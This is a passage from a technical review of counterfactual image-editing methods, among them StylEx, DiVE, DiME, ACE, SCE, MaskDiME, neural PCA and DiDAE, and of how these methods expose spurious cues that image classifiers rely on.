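which measures how far the classifier's probabilities for the reconstruction *x′* differ from those for the original *x*. A reconstruction that looks right to a person but has lost a detail the classifier uses incurs a penalty. The detail can be decisive: without the classifier's involvement, a generator trained on retinal photographs produced only healthy eyes.

After training, a program searches for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. To explain the label "dog", it takes many pictures that the classifier labels "cat" and moves each coordinate up and down, one at a time, recording the effect on the dog score. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the pictures whose label that change was enough to flip, and repeats the process with the rest. In the two-number example, changing *a* by 1 moves the score by 1 and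 changing *b* by 1 moves it by 3, so *b*, the background, would be selected first.

The user sees each selected coordinate as a before-and-after pair of pictures, with the classifier's score on each. For cats and dogs, *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) describes pairs in which the mouth opens, the pupils change shape or the ears fold. The program can also rank coordinates for one photograph, or combine several until the label flips.

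The researchers tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers also counted how often changing at most ten coordinates flipped the label, using 1,000 images for each classifier.

| Classifier | Correct answers by participants | Labels flipped by StylEx | Labels flipped without the classifier in training |
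|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Cat or dog | 93.3% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.6% | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Species of wild cat | – | 66.7% | 18.9% |

Involving the classifier made almost no difference for faces but a large difference for leaves and wild cats, where the classes differ in finer details. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates rarely flipped the label, and it took 40 to flip 94% of the labels.

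When participants in another part of the study described attributes in one to four words, all of them used "glasses" for the coordinate that most affected perceived age. Lang and Mosseri warn that StylEx "explains a classifier, not reality", so an attribute that changes the age score need not differ between younger and older people. Whether glasses count as a spurious cue depends on whether the label means a person's actual age or how old they look, since glasses may make a person look older to whoever labelled the photographs.

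The study shows that people can name the attributes, and the flipped labels show that the classifier responds to them. Neither result shows how many important attributes StylEx misses, because the researchers didn't compare its list with a planted cue. StylEx also requires training a new generator for every classifier, so it takes much more compute than latent shift.

### DiVE and edits that avoid the obvious

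Many edits flip the label correctly and so reveal no fault in the classifier. For example, removing a smile from a face should change the label "smiling". Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call such edits trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, and designed their method, DiVE, to look for non-trivial ones.

Reversing the weights in the two-number example shows the problem. If the score is 3*a* + *b*, the gradient step from (1, 1) ends at (−0.2, 0.6). The object changes three times as much as the background, so a viewer could easily overlook the background change. If the search has to keep *a* at 1, it must lower *b* to −3. The background then changes drastically while the object stays the same, producing a false counterfactual that exposes the cue.

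To decide which latent numbers to hold fixed, DiVE estimates how strongly each affects the classifier. It uses the Fisher information matrix,

*F* = E[*g g*ᵀ], with *g* = ∇_z log *p*(*y* | *z*),

where *p*(*y* | *z*) is the classifier's probability for label *y* on the picture decoded from *z*. Each entry on the diagonal is the average squared slope of the log-probability along one latent number. With the score 3*a* + *b*, the entries for *a* and *b* are in the ratio 9 to 1, so DiVE would freeze *a*. The other entries show which latent numbers affect the classifier together. The full version of DiVE uses them to sort the numbers into groups, since several numbers may all contribute to a smile.

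Freezing the strongest influence makes sense only if that influence is the object, but in a Clever Hans classifier it is the spurious cue. With the original score *a* + 3*b*, freezing the largest entry would hide the background's influence by allowing edits only to the object. DiVE reduces this danger by producing several edits of each photograph and allowing different latent numbers to change in each, so at least one edit can still change the cue. It also penalises large changes to the picture and the latent code, and its simpler versions penalise edits that resemble one another.

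Rodríguez and colleagues counted an edit as non-trivial if it flipped the classifier's label while a separate face-recognition network still gave the original one. For a classifier of the label "young", 5% of the edits from progressive exaggeration were non-trivial, compared with 19% for the xGEMs search with an improved autoencoder and 51% for the full version of DiVE. The xGEMs search reached 35% with DiVE's autoencoder, which separated the attributes better, so that autoencoder accounted for about half of DiVE's advantage. Freezing influential numbers one by one instead of in groups gave 43%, no better than DiVE without any freezing.

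The advantage nearly disappeared when Rodríguez and colleagues asked 20 people whether edited faces still had the attribute in question. By their answers, 42% of the full version's edits were non-trivial, against 38% for xGEMs. This test covered many attributes rather than only "young", so these percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. But the participants' answers agreed only weakly with the network's (correlations of 0.17 to 0.37), and the large lead may partly reflect the network's own errors.

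The planted-cue test used a smile classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women. If the classifier relied on gender, edits that flipped its label should often change the person's apparent gender. The table shows how often they did, both for this classifier and for one trained without the skew.

| Edit | Training data | Progressive exaggeration | xGEMs with improved autoencoder | DiVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
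| Towards "smiling" | Skewed | 12% | 29% | 22% |
| Towards "smiling" | Not skewed | 7% | 13% | 10% |
| Towards "not smiling" | Skewed | 35% | 33% | 36% |
| Towards "not smiling" | Not skewed | 8% | 15% | 7% |

All three methods changed gender more often for the skewed classifier, so all three detected the cue. DiVE was not consistently better at this than xGEMs, although its edited faces looked more like the original person. The percentages also understate the fault, because an edit can flip the label by changing the mouth without changing gender, even when the classifier depends heavily on gender. The skewed classifier's accuracy differed between men and women by about 75 percentage points on smiling faces and 67 on unsmiling ones. A cue that appears in a minority of edits may therefore still cause most of the errors.

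Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the autoencoder must be trained on the classes it edits. They trained one on 32 letters and used it to examine a classifier of 16 other letters, each of which appeared only in its own set of fonts. DiVE still found edits that changed the classifier's answer without turning one letter into another. The pictures were black and white and only 32 pixels wide, so this was much simpler than editing an unfamiliar kind of photograph.

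## Editing with diffusion models

Unlike the GANs and autoencoders above, a diffusion model can start from the photograph itself, partly buried in noise, so the general layout survives without a short code having to describe it. The editing loop has five steps:

1. Add noise to the photograph *x*₀, stopping well before nothing recognisable remains.
2. Let the diffusion model propose a slightly less noisy picture.
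3. Compute the gradient of the classifier's score for the new label and shift the proposal in that direction.
4. Shift the proposal back towards the original a little, so that the edit stays small.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left, then check the label.

The starting noise level limits what the edit can change. A little noise hides only fine detail, so the model can redraw only that. Heavy noise also hides the layout, so the model may produce a different scene. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) tried starting a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to pure noise, and chose half for their method, DVCE.

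Step 3 is classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021 for generating pictures of a chosen class. At each step a diffusion model draws the next picture at random from a bell-shaped distribution with mean *μ* and spread *Σ*. Guidance moves the mean:

new mean = *μ*(*x*ₜ) + *Σ*(*x*ₜ) · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*ₜ),

where *p*(*y* | *x*ₜ) is the classifier's probability for the label *y* on the noisy picture *x*ₜ.

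### Ordinary classifiers and noisy pictures

Dhariwal and Nichol trained a special classifier on noisy pictures to supply that probability. This doesn't help someone who wants to examine an existing classifier, because a specially trained one may rely on different cues. But an ordinary classifier wasn't trained on noisy pictures, so its gradient on them is a poor guide. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) tested this on a small set of faces in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*. Adding and removing noise without guidance flipped 8.6% of the labels. Guidance from the classifier's gradient on the noisy pictures raised this only to 19.7%. Their method, DiME, which gives the classifier clean pictures, flipped 97.9%.

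DVCE uses a shortcut to get a clean picture. The diffusion model predicts the noise in *x*ₜ at every step anyway, so one can subtract it:

*x̂*₀ = (*x*ₜ − √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) · *ε̂*) / √*ᾱ*ₜ,

where *ε̂* is the predicted noise and *ᾱ*ₜ is the usual symbol for the quantity called *a*ₜ in the earlier formula for adding noise. This is that formula solved for the original photograph. DVCE gives the estimate *x̂*₀ to the classifier and carries the gradient back to *x*ₜ.

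For a pixel with the value 0.5, noise of 1 and *ᾱ*ₜ = 0.64, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. If the model predicts noise of 0.9 instead of 1, its estimate of the original value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575, an error of 0.075. At *ᾱ*ₜ = 0.04, where noise dominates, the same mistake of 0.1 would put the estimate off by about 0.49. The classifier therefore gets its least reliable pictures early in the edit, when the model sets the coarse features.

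DiME avoids the rough estimate by denoising completely. At each step it runs the diffusion model, unguided, from the current noisy picture to a finished one and computes the classifier's gradient on the result. Carrying the gradient back through the whole run, as *DiG-IN* does, would take too much memory, so DiME treats the noise as fixed. By the formula above, a change of 1 in *x*ₜ then changes the clean picture by 1/√*ᾱ*ₜ, so DiME multiplies the gradient by that number.

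The full runs make DiME slow. It starts 60 steps from the end and needs runs of about 60, 59, 58 steps and so on, so editing one face uses the diffusion model roughly 1,800 times. FastDiME, a later variant, replaces the full runs with the one-step estimate.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes. DiME flipped 97.6% of the labels for "smile" and 98.9% for "young". They also compared the pictures' realism using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. DiME's smile edits scored 3.17, while DiVE's scored 36.8 when the researchers ran DiVE long enough to flip 92% of the labels.

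DiME's smile edits changed 3.72 of the 40 attributes on average and DiVE's changed 4.63. Researchers usually count fewer changes as better, but Jeanneret and colleagues were cautious about this advantage because the count penalises edits that reveal a spurious cue, which have to change the cue as well as the object. They proposed checking instead whether attributes change together in the edits as often as they occur together in the labels. The two methods were almost equal on that measure (2.30 for DiME and 2.36 for DiVE, where lower is better). It also has a weakness, because a classifier need not rely on every correlation in its training labels.

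### Label flips that nobody can see

Clean pictures do not solve the problem of adversarial examples. A 256 × 256 colour picture consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by its full range would move the classifier's score by 0.01. Changing every number by 1/255 of its range, each in the direction that moves the score the intended way, would then move the score by 196,608 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 7.7. That could easily flip the label, yet a person would see no difference. The gradient points towards this kind of change because it includes every tiny influence, whether or not the influences form a visible feature.

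Augustin and colleagues had this problem with ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, where the edits hardly changed the pictures even with the denoised estimate. They therefore added a second classifier that resists adversarial examples, because the gradients of such robust classifiers tend to produce visible features. If the robust classifier's gradient points more than 30° away from the examined classifier's gradient, DVCE rotates it until the angle is 30°. A small step in the resulting direction still raises the examined classifier's score.

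It is hard to tell whether the cues in an edited picture come from the examined classifier or the helper. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, argue that the helper confounds DVCE's edits, and *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) makes a similar objection. At 30°, the combined direction is about 0.87 parts examined classifier to 0.5 parts helper, but the examined classifier's part produced almost nothing visible when used alone. When Augustin and colleagues narrowed the angle to 15° or less, the features of the new class often did not appear. Much of what a person sees may therefore come from the helper.

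There is also evidence that the examined classifier affects the edits. Swapping in two other robust helpers changed the edits about as little as changing the random noise did, although all three helpers may have learned similar cues. Stronger evidence is that edits towards "Granny Smith" added text to the picture when the robust model was itself being examined, but not when it was only the helper for two ordinary classifiers.

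The cues that DVCE exposed make sense given the training photographs. Edits towards "white shark" added the bars of a cage, because many ImageNet photographs of white sharks show cages that protect divers. Edits towards "tench", a fish, added human hands and faces, because anglers often hold up their catch. For the two ordinary classifiers, only some of the edits contained such cues. Edits towards "bee" produced flowers but no bee, as *DiffExplainer* later found too. The researchers conclude in Machine Learning for Science that the classifier has learned to predict "bee" from flowers alone. Edits towards "tiger cat" produced the face of a tiger, which led them to discover that the training photographs for that class of domestic cat mistakenly include tigers.

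### Using the diffusion model as a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start from an adversarial attack and make it visible. Their method, ACE, needs no robust helper. It searches for a changed picture *x′* that minimises

*loss*(*f*(*F*(*x′*)), new label) + *λ* · *distance*(*x′*, *x*),

where *F* is a filter that adds a little noise to the picture and lets the diffusion model remove it again. The filter wipes out most faint patterns before the picture reaches the classifier, so the attack has to make changes that survive denoising, such as a raised corner of the mouth. On CelebA the filter uses only 5 of 50 noise steps, few enough for ACE to carry the gradient back through all of them.

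The filter also alters details unrelated to the label, such as hair. ACE therefore marks the regions that changed most and runs the denoising again, replacing everything outside them with the original photograph, noised to the same level. This step, called RePaint, reduced the average number of attributes changed in the smile edits from 3.48 to 2.94 without lowering the share of flipped labels.

On street scenes, ACE also flipped a classifier's choice between "forward" and "slow down" in over 99% of cases. It succeeded less often on ImageNet, where it flipped 47% or 81% of the labels between zebras and sorrel horses, depending on how it measured distance.

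Jeanneret and colleagues then checked two of its suggestions on new photographs. Many edits from "young" to "old" added a frown, and when one person frowned for the camera in an otherwise unchanged scene, the classifier's answer changed from young to old. Edits towards "smile" raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. In the new photographs, the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up made it more confident. The frown and make-up tests are good because they compare the same person with and without the cue. The cheekbone test made no such comparison, and there were too few photographs to estimate how often any of these cues causes an error.

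Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, filters the classifier's gradient rather than the image. It uses a version of Stable Diffusion to predict noise with and without the name of the new class. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the diffusion model would move the latent code to draw that class. At each position in the code, LDCE keeps the classifier's gradient only if it points in roughly the same direction, and otherwise sets it to zero.

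On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with a diffusion model trained on the same classes, this filter made the edits more realistic (FID fell from 21.7 to 14.0). It also reduced the share of flipped labels from 98.4% to 83.1%, though some of the lost flips were probably adversarial. The filter may also discard cues the classifier really uses. For example, if the diffusion model doesn't associate a source tag with horses, the filter could remove a gradient that adds one, even if the classifier depended on the tag.

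Farid and colleagues used LDCE to find knowledge gaps in a standard ImageNet classifier. They took photographs that the classifier had mislabelled and edited them until it labelled them correctly. One edit gave a young bald eagle the white head that the species develops only as an adult. Other edits suggested that the classifier mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. These errors proved common. When the researchers collected 50 photographs of each subject from the internet, the classifier mislabelled 88% of the young eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals.

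### Three demands on a counterfactual image

All these methods reward an edit for looking realistic and staying close to the original. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too narrow, since a blurry edit that exposes the cue is more useful than a realistic one that doesn't. They build their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), around three requirements from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems.

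Fidelity means the edit should reflect how the classifier behaves in general. Even among realistic pictures, a classifier's score has small local dips, and a search for the nearest flip tends to fall into one. SCE therefore trains a second network to copy the classifier's outputs, using training techniques and a network design that smooth out the dips. The search follows the copy's gradient, filtered through a diffusion model, and the original classifier determines when the label has flipped.

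An edit is understandable if it changes only a few features and changes them clearly. If a face is close to the border between "smiling" and "serious", a definite change to the mouth is easier to understand than a faint mixture of unrelated changes, even if the mixture is smaller. SCE penalises scattered changes and applies RePaint after every step of the search, whereas ACE applies it only at the end.

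Sufficiency means that the user should get enough different edits to see everything that matters. After finding one edit, SCE blocks those changes and searches only in other directions. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first edit removed the bow tie, the second has to leave it in place and might remove the hat. DiME and ACE can only run again with new random noise, which may produce the same edit.

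When SCE was applied to a classifier for blond hair, one edit changed the hair colour and another changed features associated with gender, revealing a spurious cue that a single edit could have missed.

To test fidelity, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of each classifier and counted how many of the edits that flipped the original's label also flipped the copy's. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network should usually fail on the other. The table multiplies this share by the share of attempts that flipped the original's label, which gives the percentage of all attempts that worked on both networks. In the two "tag" rows, the researchers had planted a copyright tag that correlated with smiling. As in Delzer and Bender's tests, the confounder is the brightness of the background for the squares and the hospital for the tissue images.

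| Classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 91% | 78% | 97% | 75% |
| Blond hair | 59% | 39% | 41% | 89% |
| Smile with tag | 11% | 9% | 19% | 94% |
| Smile with tag, different type of network | 14% | 8% | 32% | 42% |
| Brightness of a square | 9% | 9% | 3% | 96% |
| Cancer in tissue | 41% | 47% | 16% | 53% |

The older methods did well on ordinary smiles, the usual benchmark, but much worse on most of the classifiers with planted cues. DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels in the first tag test, but only about one in eight of those flips carried over to the copy. On the squares, none of DiME's successful edits mainly changed the background, although the classifier relied on it. A penalty on changes makes a background cue harder to find, as with the counterfactuals in *DiG-IN*.

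SCE's lead is probably somewhat inflated. It searches using one trained copy and is tested on another, so its edits may suit such copies particularly well. Its advantage on tissue was also small, and it found no edit for 47% of the tissue images.

In tests on the squares, SCE flipped only 2% of the labels when the smooth copy was removed. Without the lock, it still flipped 98%, but the two edits of each picture became nearly identical. Their difference fell from 95.5 to 7.4, on a scale where 0 means that both edits changed the same features in the same proportions.

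### Confining the edit to a region

DiME's guidance acts on the whole picture, so a smile edit may also alter the hair or the background, and the viewer can't tell which change affected the classifier. ACE corrects this afterwards with a fixed mask. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *MaskDiME* that a fixed mask can't follow a face whose expression changes during the edit, so they compute a new mask at every step.

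MaskDiME uses the one-step denoised estimate to find the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other edits. Guidance acts only on these pixels, and the rest come from the original photograph, noised to the current level. A second, smaller mask inside the first controls which parts of the denoised estimate the classifier receives at the next step, with the original photograph filling in the rest. Without the second mask, the classifier's gradient fades as the picture approaches the new label, and the terms that preserve the original outweigh it.

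Guo and colleagues added the parts one at a time for smiles on CelebA:

| Version | Labels flipped | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DiME, with full denoising runs | 97.2% | 3.17 |
| One-step estimate, no mask | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| The same with guidance eight times as strong | 100% | 15.94 |
| The same with a fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 |

Using the one-step estimate alone made DiME much worse. Stronger guidance restored the label flips but damaged the images, and the moving masks fixed most of that damage. The combined method, MaskDiME, is more than 30 times as fast as DiME. It also flipped 100% of the labels on two collections of street scenes. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, it flipped at least 99.7%, while DiME flipped none.

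The FID figures exaggerate the gain in realism, because an edited photograph that is mostly unchanged will still resemble real photographs. A fairer version of FID splits the collection in half and compares edited images from one half with real images from the other. On that measure, MaskDiME scored 3.29 and DiME 4.89, which narrows the gap from a factor of more than 4 to about 1.5.

A mask also limits which cues an edit can show. A copyright tag fits inside 5% or 10% of a picture, but a tint that covers a whole tissue sample does not. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier's gradients can misplace the mask when there are many classes, and that without known right answers, it is hard to check whether the edits reveal the true causes of a decision.

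### Building named concepts into the generator

With all of these methods, a person still has to look at the edited picture and name what changed. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) instead builds named attributes into the generator. Its method, C-VCE, adds a concept bottleneck to the middle of the diffusion network. This layer has one number for each attribute, such as "smiling" or "young". At every denoising step, the network estimates these numbers from the noisy picture and uses them to predict the noise. A user can overwrite a number, for example changing "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the rest of the network generates the picture to match. A mask based on gradients keeps the other regions close to the original.

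Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes, again using smiles on CelebA. C-VCE flipped slightly fewer labels (97.9% against 99.8%) but changed the pixels 31% less on average. A face detector failed to find a face in 2.4% of C-VCE's pictures and 3.8% of the DVCE version's. The DVCE version's edits also sometimes had glowing teeth.

The named concepts limit what someone can learn about an existing classifier. The generator's concept of a smile determines what the edit looks like, while an outside classifier only helps to place the mask and scores the result. If the classifier relies on something that isn't on the list of concepts, such as a watermark, there is no number to change to test for it.

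C-VCE also rarely produces unusual combinations. When the researchers asked for beards on women, which are rare in CelebA, the DVCE variant flipped the label in 75% of cases and C-VCE in 1.3%. They present this as respect for the training data, and it does avoid some unnatural pictures. But testing whether a beard classifier relies on other signs of gender requires pictures of bearded women, because only unusual combinations separate the beard from the features that normally accompany it.

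## From single images to a ranked list of the cues a classifier uses

A counterfactual image explains one decision. Someone auditing a classifier usually wants to know which cues push photographs towards the label "freight car" in general, and which of them does so most often. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) formally distinguishes local explanations, which concern one instance, from global ones, which concern a whole class. One of its global explanations is a set of feature values whose absence always leads the classifier to a different label. Spurious cues rarely meet that condition, because a classifier that responds to graffiti can still recognise a clean freight car. An auditor needs to know which cues can change the classifier's label, even if it doesn't always need them.

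Hundreds of separate edits do not by themselves produce a ranked list of cues. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) points out that most methods generate each edit independently and often do not show which visible changes influenced the classifier. Its method finds a single direction in a generator's latent space that yields counterfactual images for a whole dataset, using variations of just one image to get information about the classifier. A shared direction is easier to study than unrelated edits. But a list of cues needs separate candidates, and a single direction can mix several cues, as the gradient step did in the two-number example.

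### Splitting a class into components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for "harmful" cues, which produce the label on their own when the object is absent. A bird feeder is harmful if the classifier labels it "hummingbird" when no bird is there, but not if it only makes the classifier more confident about a visible hummingbird.

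Their method starts from the last layer of the network. That layer multiplies the activation *φ*ⱼ(*x*) of each neuron by a weight *w*ₖⱼ and adds up the products to get the score for class *k*:

*fₖ(x)* = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ *φ*ⱼ(*x*) + *b*ₖ.

The researchers took these products for every training photograph of the class and applied principal component analysis. This standard technique finds the directions in which the photographs differ most from one another, each at right angles to the rest. Because it only changes the coordinates, the score is still an exact sum:

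*fₖ(x)* = *constant*ₖ + Σₗ *α*ₗ(*x*),

where *α*ₗ(*x*) is the contribution of component *l*. The contributions average zero over the training photographs of the class, so the constant is the score of an average member.

Suppose the constant for "fireboat" is 10 and only two components matter, one for the shape of the boat and one for jets of water. A photograph of a fountain might get −4 for the missing boat and +5 for the jet. It would then score 11, higher than an average fireboat.

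This method, called neural PCA, has an advantage over inspecting single neurons. The network has 2,048 neurons for 1,000 classes, so many neurons serve several classes, and the most important neurons for one class often respond to the same photographs. For "hummingbird", the bird feeder appeared among the network's top five components but not among the top five neurons examined for the earlier catalogue behind Salient ImageNet, which used the same network.

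People still have to decide what each component means. For each class, the program took the 128 components that varied most and made a picture for each by starting from plain grey and raising *α*ₗ. It kept the ten components whose pictures the classifier assigned most confidently to the class. This step used an adversarially robust classifier because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise.

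A person then looked at each component's picture, the five training photographs with the largest *α*ₗ, and heatmaps of all six. The person marked the component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the photographs consistently contained that same thing, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

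### Photographs with the cue but not the object

The grey-start pictures are ideal images and have the weaknesses already described, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs to confirm the cues. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages by *α*ₗ and searched the highest-ranked ones for photographs with the cue but without the object.

For "freight car", the cue was graffiti. Among the 625 top pictures that the robust classifier labelled "freight car", the researchers found 179 that contained no freight car but got the same label from three ordinary classifiers. ImageNet's test photographs would not reveal this fault, because ImageNet has no class for painted walls. Neuhaus and colleagues call it a class extension, meaning that the classifier applies the label to a whole kind of picture that the test set leaves out.

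The water jet caused a different problem, errors on a class that the classifiers were trained to recognise. Jets appear in ImageNet's photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the classifiers labelled many fountains "fireboat". A single cue can cause both problems. The classifiers labelled photographs of empty feeders "hummingbird", and they did the same with photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

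The researchers turned 100 of the cues into a test set called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph contained the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to give it the wrong label. The ideal image with the arm did not show whether something that accompanies dumbbells could produce the label by itself, but "dumbbell" is one of the 100 classes in the test set, which shows that it can for at least some later classifiers.

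To score a classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues compared its confidence on these photographs and on ordinary test photographs of the object. The score is an AUC, the chance that a photograph with the object gets a higher confidence than one with only the cue. A classifier that ignored the cue should score 1. The robust classifier averaged 0.63 over the 100 classes. A much more accurate modern network, ConvNeXt-L, averaged 0.80 when trained on the usual 1,000 classes and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. In the larger version, flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own labels, so training penalizes the network for confusing them with flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

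A model with a high average score can still have a serious fault. For "quill", where the cue is handwriting, the better ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the pages of handwriting as "quill". Its score was high because it was less confident about those pages than about real quills.

It is hard to say how often the cues cause errors in practice, because every photograph was chosen for having fooled at least two classifiers. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, the researchers gathered ten photographs each of bird feeders, canal-side buildings and US flags without consulting any classifier. The robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". The samples are tiny, and the researchers had found the cues in this same network, but the rates are far too high to be explained by how the photographs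 were selected.

### Painting the cue into a photograph

Editing an image can isolate the effect of graffiti, which a found photograph cannot do because a graffiti-covered wall differs from other walls in many ways. DVCE, the diffusion editor with a robust helper, normally uses one gradient to reach the new label and another to stay close to the original. Neuhaus and colleagues added a third gradient that raises *α*ₗ. Edits towards "freight car" painted graffiti onto the scene and changed the robust classifier's prediction, without drawing any part of a freight car. Edits towards "fireboat" added a jet of water but no boat.

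This is more convincing because the ordinary gradient for the new label had twice the weight of the gradient for the cue, so the editor was free to draw wheels or a hull. However, the researchers presented the edits as examples and did not count how often they worked.

*DiG-IN* later checked the same catalogue with a different generator. The water cue behind its "great white shark" edit was a component from that catalogue, and raising it had the same effect on a photograph of an alligator. The researchers also tested the fireboat component on photographs of other classes.

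Searching millions of photographs for each cue is slow, and some cues are rare. In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation*, MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of the cues instead. For each of six classes, they chose six photographs from Spurious ImageNet and trained the model to associate them with a made-up word in the caption. They also added a training term that used a robust classifier's features to compare the generated pictures with the reference photographs. They then generated 75 pictures per class and kept them all.

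Depending on the model, the four classifiers labelled 95% to 100% of the generated graffiti pictures "freight car", compared with 73% to 99% of the photographs in Spurious ImageNet. For water jets and "fireboat", the ranges were 80% to 85% for generated pictures and 45% to 68% for photographs. The comparison favours the generator because the six reference photographs fooled all four classifiers, whereas many in the full set fool only some. A fairer baseline would be other photographs chosen in the same way.

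The generated pictures were also less flexible than one would expect from a caption-driven model. When MaungMaung and colleagues asked for the hummingbird cue, a red flower, on a beach or in a market, the pictures reliably fooled the classifiers only if the new background was blurred. Neither a flower of another colour nor a backpack in the style of the red flower produced the label "hummingbird". The cue therefore seems to be a combination of colour, shape and setting, which "red flower" describes only roughly.

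### How DiDAE tests a direction

Neural PCA describes one robust network, and a person has to inspect ten components for every class. Neither step ranks the cues of some other classifier that an auditor has been given. DiDAE, short for disentangled diffusion autoencoder, was built to do this. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, start from a list of thousands of possible directions and test which of them change the classifier's answer. The procedure has six steps:

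1. A frozen encoder turns the photograph into a representation *z*, a list of numbers. For everyday photographs the encoder is CLIP's image network, which produces 768 numbers.
2. A dictionary describes *z* as an average representation plus certain amounts of named directions: *z* ≈ *z̄* + *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … . For any one photograph, most of the amounts are zero.
3. The program fits a simple linear formula *P(z)* = *w* · *z* + *b* to the classifier's scores, so that *P* is positive for one label and negative for the other. A penalty removes directions that contribute little to the formula. The rest are the candidates.
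4. For each candidate, the program moves the amount *c*ₖ to the highest or lowest value observed in a set of validation photographs, whichever brings *P* closer to the other label.
5. If the edit changes the sign of *P*, a decoder draws the edited representation as a picture. It reuses noise recovered from the original photograph, which helps to preserve the pose and layout.
6. The real classifier labels the picture, and the encoder reads it again to check that the intended amount moved in the intended direction.

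An edit counts as a verified flip only if the real classifier changes its answer and the second reading confirms the move. The program ranks the directions by their number of verified flips.

For everyday photographs, the researchers used an existing public dictionary of 6,144 directions. It was made by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few active entries in a long list. The dictionary had not been fitted to the classifier under examination, and the classifier doesn't even have to use the same encoder, because the linear formula connects the two. In the ImageNet tests, the dictionary described CLIP's representations while the classifier used features from another network, DINOv3.

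Unlike the diffusion models in the previous section, the decoder is controlled by an image's representation. During training it received each photograph's representation from the frozen encoder, so it learned to generate images that match the representation it is given. An edit therefore requires only one addition to the representation and one run of the decoder, with no gradients from the classifier.

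### How far an edit has to go

Moving the representation by a step *δ* along direction *v* changes the linear formula to *P(z)* + *δ*(*w* · *v*). Setting this to zero gives the step that lands exactly on the boundary between the labels:

*δ** = −*P(z)* / (*w* · *v*).

If *P(z)* = 2 and *w* · *v* = 0.5, the necessary step is −2/0.5 = −4. If the lowest amount in the validation photographs is 3 below the current one, the edit stops at −3, where *P* is still 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. By the formula, this direction cannot flip the label on this photograph, so the program skips it without drawing anything. For a direction with *w* · *v* = 1, the necessary step would be −2, but the program would still go to −3, which makes the change easier to see.

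An earlier version of the method, described in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), had no such limit. It used the step that exactly reversed the formula's value, in this example from 2 to −2. That step is −8, which might require an amount of the feature that no photograph contains. Tests of fixed step sizes on faces show why the limit was added. Small steps hardly altered the picture, and large ones produced images that no longer resembled faces.

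The limit applies to each direction separately, so a picture can still be unrealistic if it combines normal amounts in a way that no photograph does. The limit can also be too strict for a dictionary with thousands of narrow directions, because changing only one often isn't enough to reach the boundary. Bender and colleagues therefore changed two directions at once for a classifier that told crocodiles from lizards, lowering one and raising the other. Some of the edits replaced the rocks behind a lizard with grass without changing the animal.

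### Freight cars on an empty track

The main test used a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs of freight cars and passenger cars, with no planted cue. The strongest dictionary direction in these photographs was named "trains", which describes both classes and so doesn't explain how the classifier chooses between them.

DiDAE's ranking was more informative. Only four of the 6,144 directions had any verified flips. The first changed the body of the car, which is real evidence. The second was a view down a railway track, with 40 verified flips, and the third was graffiti.

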